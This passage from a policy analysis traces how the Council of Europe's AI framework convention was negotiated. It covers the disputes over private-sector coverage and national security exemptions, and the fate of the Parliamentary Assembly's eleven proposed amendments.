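There is little sign that her proposals changed the result. She did not claim credit for any clause, though her report would have been a natural place to do so. She also wrote that some of the amendments she recommended in April 2024 came from proposals she had already made to the CAI, so negotiators had not adopted those proposals, at least in the form she wanted. Even where the treaty matches her views, the wording would be hard to trace to her, because CAHAI, human rights bodies and several governments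 wanted many of the same things.

### The bargaining over private actors

Governments disagreed from the start about how far the treaty should cover companies. At the September 2022 meeting, some delegations suggested that it focus mainly on public authorities. The EU could not yet take an official position on the draft, because its member states did not authorise the European Commission to negotiate until that November. The Commission's main aim was a treaty fully consistent with the AI Act, which covers both public and private bodies.

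By June 2023 the United States wanted the treaty to cover only the public sector, unless a country chose to extend it to companies. The EU opposed this, according to *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down*, a Euractiv report. The July working draft did not adopt the American proposal. It dropped an explicit statement that the treaty applied to public and private actors, but its article on scope did not distinguish between them.

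The December draft set out the disagreement in three options:

- **Option A** applied the treaty to any AI activity that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whoever carried it out.
- **Option B** applied it to public authorities and bodies acting for them. For private entities, each party would only have to "take appropriate steps" to realise the treaty's aims.
- **Option C** started with the same broad scope as Option A, but implementing clauses later in the text made the duties unequal. States would ensure that public authorities met the treaty's requirements, and would address risks from private entities "progressively".

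Ævarsdóttir supported Option A, in line with the Assembly's 2020 position.

The January 2024 meeting did not settle whether the treaty would cover private companies. The law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) described a stalemate in which the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign if it did. American industry was also lobbying the State Department. In its *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024), SIIA, a software industry association, argued that binding standards for companies would hand US regulatory authority to "an unelected European body" while American lawmakers were still debating their own rules.

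That argument overstates what the treaty could do, since it would bind the United States only if the United States chose to join. Civil society groups answered it differently in their own letter to Secretary of State Antony Blinken, which Ævarsdóttir quotes. They wrote that if some provisions conflicted with American law, the United States could seek an exception for itself without asking all other countries to give up safeguards they were ready to accept.

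New proposals before the final plenary in March took up this idea and would have let a state opt out of applying the treaty to private entities. One version attached strict conditions and still required the state to take appropriate steps against risks from companies. Ævarsdóttir preferred Option A but would have accepted such an opt-out, because full coverage would have remained the default and probably only a minority of states would have opted out.

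The drafting group chose a system of declarations instead. Under Article 3, every party must address the risks and impacts of private AI activities "in a manner conforming with the object and purpose" of the treaty. It must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". The treaty therefore does not fully cover private actors by default, and a state that chooses other measures does not have to meet the conditions in the opt-out proposal. Ævarsdóttir called the system "à la carte" and thought it would make the treaty's obligations less certain and predictable.

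She saw some value in the compromise and regarded its reporting requirement as compensation for the unequal scope. Parties must report, within two years of joining and periodically afterwards, on what they do about private actors. She considered it unrealistic to reopen the bargain and proposed no amendment on it.

At the June 2024 conference, Wolfgang Benedek of the University of Graz asked what a binding treaty added if states could implement it through company self-regulation. His concern was fair, because the explanatory report does allow voluntary measures. Fairchild replied that an incomplete treaty was better than none and that later protocols could improve the text. Hernández Ramos said the 27 EU states would have no problem because the AI Act already regulated companies, but Schneider doubted it would be that simple. Neither answer does much to address the concern for the 19 Council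 of Europe members outside the EU, where the declarations matter most.

### National security and defence

Negotiators treated defence as outside the treaty from the beginning. The zero draft followed CAHAI in excluding it, and its presenters said the exclusion would not reduce the protection people already had under international law. National security was different because the Council of Europe's Statute does not exclude it.

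The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2023) listed both subjects as possible grounds for restricting the treaty's principles. A state could use only restrictions that its domestic law and international obligations already permitted. By then governments were also discussing a broader exemption for security, and the December draft offered four versions of a clause on it. Under two of them, a state would not have to apply the treaty when using AI to protect essential national security interests, as long as it complied with international law. Another preserved a state's ability to take whatever security measures "it determines are necessary", which left the judgement largely to the state.

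The remaining version, confusingly also called Option C, allowed a state to restrict the treaty's provisions only if the activity was necessary to protect essential security interests and complied with international law. The treaty would still have applied, and the state would have had to justify any restriction.

The March text excluded activities "related to the protection of" national security interests, whether or not the interests were essential or the activities necessary. It still required those activities to comply with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions. It excluded matters of national defence separately, without those conditions. According to the explanatory report, ordinary law enforcement remains covered unless national security interests are at stake.

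Ævarsdóttir was firmer on security than on companies, and wrote that she could not accept a full exemption. The European Convention on Human Rights already requires security measures that interfere with rights to be lawful, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. Convention 108+ on data protection also covers security, with exceptions. She did not think the reference to international law solved the problem, because states already had those obligations and would not have to report on their use of the exemption.

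She accepted that the Statute excluded defence but argued that human rights treaties still apply to military activities. She wanted the treaty to handle defence and national security through limited restrictions, with wording based partly on the December draft's Option C for national security.

### The objections of March 2024

As the final meeting began on 11 March, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's data protection authority, warned that the draft was so general and "largely declarative" that states would each apply it differently. The Supervisor also objected to limiting the treaty to public authorities, since ministers had asked for an instrument that applied across sectors. It further objected to the lack of "red lines", meaning uses of AI that the treaty would ban.

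The final text partly met the objection about scope by requiring every party to do something about private actors. It did not add red lines. The March text leaves each party to decide which uses are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Schneider and the secretariat had said when presenting the zero draft in 2022 that states needed some discretion on that sensitive question. The negotiators' main defence of the text's generality, which Fairchild and Hernández Ramos later gave, was that more detailed rules would have lost some of the participating states.

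The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights published her recommendations on 13 March. She wanted states to protect people from abuses by both public and private actors, and she wanted any exemption to be based on law, necessary and proportionate. She also called for clear criteria for bans and an explicit right to human review of automated decisions. The draft required accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations, but only the explanatory report mentioned human review.

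Civil society groups made similar demands. In an open letter published by ARTICLE 19, *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*, they called for the treaty to cover the public and private sectors equally, with no blanket exemptions for security or defence. The signatories included CINGO and AlgorithmWatch, which had followed the negotiations as observers.

The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI), another observer, gave a more mixed assessment at the end of the final plenary. It welcomed the possibility of lodging complaints and the principle of human dignity, and acknowledged that others had shown goodwill in dealing with obstacles. But it criticised the scope, the weak oversight arrangements and phrases such as "where appropriate", and objected that frequent references to domestic law undermined the purpose of a common international standard. The explanatory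 report addresses this last point by stating that such references should apply only where domestic law protects human rights better than international law does.

Jan Kleijssen, who directed this work at the Council of Europe until January 2023, agreed that the draft fell short of CAHAI's final report and that the process had become less open than intended. He thought the Conference of the Parties could still make the treaty effective, as similar committees had done for the organisation's conventions on data protection and cybercrime.

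The CAI's minutes record no reply to ENNHRI's criticisms at the meeting. According to the Council of Europe's *10th Plenary Meeting* (2024), the committee took note of the statement, approved the drafting group's revised text, and told the secretariat to send it to the Committee of Ministers.

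## What did the Assembly's 2024 opinion ask for, and what became of it?

In April 2024 the Assembly welcomed the draft treaty, regretted its treatment of private actors and proposed eleven amendments. The Committee of Ministers put none of them into the treaty and gave no reasons. The Assembly's remaining hope was ratification, when each state must say how it will deal with AI in the private sector.

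### The timetable

The CAI sent its draft to the Committee of Ministers on 15 March 2024, the day after its final negotiating session. The Committee passed the text to the Assembly on 20 March and asked for an opinion as soon as possible.

The Assembly started preparing its opinion before it had a text. Its Committee on Legal Affairs and Human Rights appointed Ævarsdóttir as rapporteur on 4 March, a week before the last round of talks began. Ævarsdóttir explained that the Assembly had promised an opinion at its April session so that ministers could adopt the treaty on time, which meant using an urgent procedure. The formal referral to her committee came on 15 April, her report is dated 16 April, and the Assembly voted on 18 April. Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May.

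### What the Assembly said

The Assembly adopted Opinion 303 unanimously, according to Agence Europe. It made only small changes to the wording of Ævarsdóttir's draft. The opinion "warmly welcomes" the finished text of the treaty. The Assembly accepted that a treaty for countries with different legal traditions would contain many general and abstract provisions, and offered to help prepare the more specific instruments that would have to follow.

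The Assembly was satisfied that the treaty reflected most of its five ethical principles from 2020. But it thought some of them, such as privacy and non-discrimination, could have been individual rights instead of principles for states to implement. Ævarsdóttir did not accept that a framework convention had to avoid rights, because the 1995 framework convention on minorities refers to them. She added that the negotiating states were already bound by treaties that recognise privacy and equality as rights, so calling them rights in the AI treaty would not have created new ones.

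Two further complaints did not lead to amendments. The Assembly wanted a clearer duty on governments to tell citizens when they use AI in procedures that end in binding legal decisions. It also thought the drafters had missed an opportunity to cover uses of AI that could help democracy, for example by making governments more accountable.

The Assembly mainly regretted that the treaty did not cover public and private actors equally. It called this "a significant loophole" and argued that it conflicted with states' positive obligations. Under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, a state must protect people from abuses by private parties as well as refrain from abuses itself.

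That argument needs some qualification, because Article 3 of the adopted treaty bars a state from using its approach to private actors to limit its existing international human rights obligations. European states therefore keep their positive obligations whatever they declare. But people could lose the treaty's more specific protections, such as its requirements on documenting AI systems and managing their risks.

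### Why the rapporteur challenged the security exemption but not the one for companies

Ævarsdóttir proposed no amendment on private actors, partly because she thought governments would not reopen such a difficult compromise. She must have had another reason too, since she did propose an amendment on national security, which governments had also bargained hard over.

Under the two compromises, every party must declare how it will deal with private AI and report on the results, but it need not declare or report on its use of the security exemption. Ævarsdóttir pointed out that if the treaty applied mainly to public bodies, exempting their security and defence work would narrow it further.

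Any government could close the gap on private actors by choosing full coverage in its declaration, without a change to the treaty, so the Assembly could lobby governments one by one. The treaty also allows states to give more protection than it requires in security matters, as elsewhere, but it has no equivalent declaration for committing to do so.

Her amendment, based partly on the December draft's Option C, would have made the treaty apply to security by default. It was moderate on security, since she dropped the word "essential", which that draft had used to qualify security interests. It was more ambitious on defence, because ministers would have had to add a subject to the treaty that the Council of Europe's Statute excludes.

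Ævarsdóttir left out some stronger demands from outside groups. Amnesty International had asked her on 11 April for clear prohibitions on practices such as public facial recognition and predictive policing. CINGO wanted negotiators to replace "seek to ensure" with "ensure" in the main provisions. She sympathised with both complaints but limited her list to changes she considered important enough and compatible with the structure of the agreed text.

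### The eleven amendments and the adopted treaty

The table compares each request with the treaty and with the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the official commentary on it.

| Assembly's request | Adopted treaty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Allow restrictions for security or defence only where necessary (Article 3.2) | States need not apply the treaty to activities "related to" protecting national security | Not adopted; the commentary describes a test of necessity and proportionality |
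| 2. Delete the separate defence exclusion (Article 3.4) | Defence remains outside the treaty | Not adopted |
| 3. Name "free and fair elections" among the democratic processes to protect (Article 5.1) | Names the separation of powers, judicial independence and access to justice | Not adopted; the commentary mentions elections |
| 4. Add an article on preserving health and the environment | No such article; the preamble mentions both | Not adopted |
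| 5. Mention judicial authorities or judicial review in the provision on complaints (Article 14.2.c) or its commentary | Complaints go to "competent authorities" | Not adopted in either place |
| 6. Mention human review (Article 15.1) | Requires "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" | Not adopted; the commentary mentions human review |
| 7. Add the environment to risk management (Article 16) | Covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Not adopted; the commentary allows assessments to consider the environment |
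| 8. Require mechanisms for bans, moratoriums or limits on incompatible uses (Article 16.4) | States must "assess the need" for a ban or other measures | Not adopted |
| 9. Add an article protecting whistleblowers | No such article | Not adopted; the commentary suggests protection as an option |
| 10. List the powers of national oversight bodies, including investigation and acting on complaints (Article 26.2) | Bodies must have "the necessary powers, expertise and resources" | Not adopted; the commentary has no list either |
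| 11. Give national parliaments and the Assembly a role in follow-up | No such article | Not adopted |

The commentary covers part of what the Assembly wanted on elections, human review, the environment and whistleblowers. Ævarsdóttir had already found all four subjects in the draft commentary and wanted them in the treaty itself, so these passages were not concessions to the opinion.

The passage on security is a possible exception. She suggested that the commentary explain the human rights test for security measures, which requires them to have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate, and the adopted commentary does so. She presented this as an addition, so ministers or their officials may have followed her suggestion. But the Commissioner for Human Rights had asked for the same test in March, and the draft commentary may already have contained some of this wording. Even if the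 Assembly secured the passage, the exemption itself did not change.

The Assembly's proposal on bans was worded similarly to the adopted text but would have required more of states. Each state would have had to create a legal means of banning or limiting incompatible uses, whereas a state can meet the adopted obligation by considering a ban and deciding against it. According to the explanatory report, states should consider bans only for unacceptable risks and be able to reverse them if the risks fall. The Assembly did not propose a common list of banned uses, though Ævarsdóttir hoped later instruments would provide one.

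The amendment on oversight bodies would have affected how the treaty works inside each country. The adopted text requires these bodies to act independently and impartially, but the commentary allows them to sit within government departments. The Assembly's list would have made it easier to judge whether such a body had enough power. As a fallback, Ævarsdóttir suggested putting more guidance on powers in the commentary, but ministers did not do that either.

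### The ministers' response

The May session papers contain only a brief response from the governments to the opinion. According to the annotated agenda, the Council of Europe's *133rd Session of the Committee of Ministers* (2024), the Ministers' Deputies approved the treaty and "took note with appreciation" of Opinion 303. They did not discuss any amendment or explain why they had left the text unchanged. The Council of Europe's list of session papers does not include a separate reply.

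Ministers adopted the treaty without debating it. The Council of Europe's *Minutes of the sitting held at the Palais de l'Europe* (2024) show that the chair put the agenda and the main decisions to them together, asked for comments on the agenda, received none and declared everything adopted. Several ministers, including those from France, Ireland and Türkiye, praised the treaty in their speeches afterwards but did not address the Assembly's objections. The Assembly's President, Theodoros Rousopoulos, did not raise them either. His speech was mostly about Ukraine, and his only remark on AI was that it must be used "as an instrument and not as a weapon".

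If governments considered the amendments individually, they probably did so earlier, among the Deputies, who had the draft on their agenda on 30 April. They appear to have made few changes to the papers. The adopted commentary still has a blank for the date of the EU's AI Act, and its passage on complaints refers to oversight bodies under Article 25, although they are in Article 26. Ævarsdóttir had quoted the same wrong article number from the draft.

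The amendment to name free and fair elections as a democratic process also failed, although few governments could have objected to it and the commentary already named them. This suggests that ministers did not want to reopen the text for anyone, whatever the merits of the request. They had good reason to be cautious. The United States, Canada, Japan and other non-members had helped negotiate the draft but had no vote in the Committee of Ministers, and they might have been less willing to sign a text that Europeans had changed without them.

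### Human review, from right to commentary

Human review means that a person checks a decision an AI system has made or influenced. In 2020 the Assembly called for human responsibility for decisions in general. It was stricter about medicine, where it wanted trained health professionals to always validate decisions. CAHAI then recommended a right to human review of public-sector decisions, and the zero draft of June 2022 included one.

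The right had disappeared from the drafts by July 2023, and the March 2024 text did not mention human review. The Assembly asked ministers to "add a reference" to human review in Article 15.1. This was much less than CAHAI had recommended, because a reference might have served only as an example of a suitable safeguard.

Ministers kept the article as it was. Under the adopted wording, if an AI system "significantly impacts upon the enjoyment of human rights", the state must ensure that the people affected have effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights, in accordance with applicable international and domestic law.

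Suppose a welfare agency uses an AI system to refuse someone a benefit. According to the explanatory report, each state assesses whether such a system has a significant impact on human rights, in light of its existing law and the circumstances. If it does, the state must ensure that the claimant's existing guarantees remain effective when the agency uses AI. A claimant entitled to human review under national law should therefore still be able to get it. Article 15 does not expressly create a rule providing for human review where national law has none.

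The commentary gives this second claimant some help. The drafters wrote that guarantees should, "for instance", include human oversight, with a person reviewing the decision before or after it takes effect. Where appropriate, the reviewer should have the competence, training and authority to do the job, and the system should have limits it cannot override. A court or oversight body could use this passage to argue that a fully automated refusal was inadequate. But ministers adopted the treaty and only "took note" of the commentary. The claimant would therefore be relying on guidance about a general obligation, and a government could answer that it had provided a different safeguard.

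The claimant might also use Article 14, which requires states to provide a way to complain and, where a system could significantly affect human rights, enough information to contest its decisions. That could lead to human review of the case, but the article does not guarantee it.

Ævarsdóttir also warned against concluding that people no longer needed human review when a system affected their rights or interests less seriously. The commentary confirms that the specific obligations in Articles 14 and 15 apply only to systems that significantly affect human rights. Mentioning human review in Article 15.1 would not have resolved her concern, because the same threshold would have applied to it.

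### What the Assembly left to ratification

In Opinion 303 the Assembly "strongly calls on" all Council of Europe members to apply Chapters II to VI of the treaty fully to private actors. These chapters contain its main obligations, including those on transparency, remedies and risk management. When a state signs or ratifies, it must declare under Article 3 whether it will apply them in this way or take other measures, and it can amend the declaration at any time. According to the explanatory report, states that choose other measures are expected to develop their approach as their regulation of companies changes, but the treaty does not prevent a state from moving in the opposite direction.

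Seven of the ten signatories in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 were Council of Europe members, none of them in the EU. The EU signed in its own right and, like every other party, has to make a declaration. To enter into force, the treaty needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members. The EU can count towards the five but not the three. The treaty then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends, so a fifth ratification on 10 January would bring it into force on 1 May.

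The Secretary General of the Council of Europe receives the declarations and must notify the other parties, so it will be possible to compare each government's choice with the Assembly's request. The declarations alone will not show how well a state protects people from private AI, because a state could accept the full obligations and enforce them poorly, or choose "other appropriate measures" and pass a strict law.

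The reports that states must send to the Conference of the Parties should provide better evidence. The Assembly wanted the Conference to review these reports properly and put peer pressure on states with weak rules for companies. Ævarsdóttir would have preferred an explicit power to monitor the treaty, but thought the Conference could do much the same through its powers to identify problems and make recommendations.

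The Conference may find this difficult. Its recommendations are not binding, and it must adopt the rules governing the format and process of the reports, as part of its rules of procedure, by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force. A state that has chosen lighter measures for companies will therefore have a say in how closely other states examine those measures, and could refuse to agree to demanding rules.

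The Assembly also wanted to take part in the Conference. The article on parliamentary involvement, which Ævarsdóttir based on the Council of Europe's convention on violence against women, would have invited the Assembly to take stock regularly of how states were implementing the treaty. Under the adopted text, the Conference consists only of representatives of the parties. It can cooperate with "relevant stakeholders" and hold public hearings, so the Assembly might be able to take part, but it has no right to attend. Observer status under the Conference's rules of procedure is probably its best chance of a regular place.

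Only a party, the Committee of Ministers or the Conference can propose amendments to the treaty in force, so the Assembly would need a government or the Conference to revive any of its eleven requests. Every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect. The drafters intended this procedure mainly for minor changes and expected larger ones to come through protocols.

The Assembly has more freedom to promote ratification, because its members can question ministers and vote on the treaty in their national parliaments. It gave this work to its Sub-Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, and asked it to approach member states, observer states and countries with partner parliaments. Ministers also wanted wide ratification, and told their deputies to promote it on the day they adopted the treaty. But they did not join the Assembly's call for full coverage of private actors,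 so its members would have to persuade their own governments on that point.
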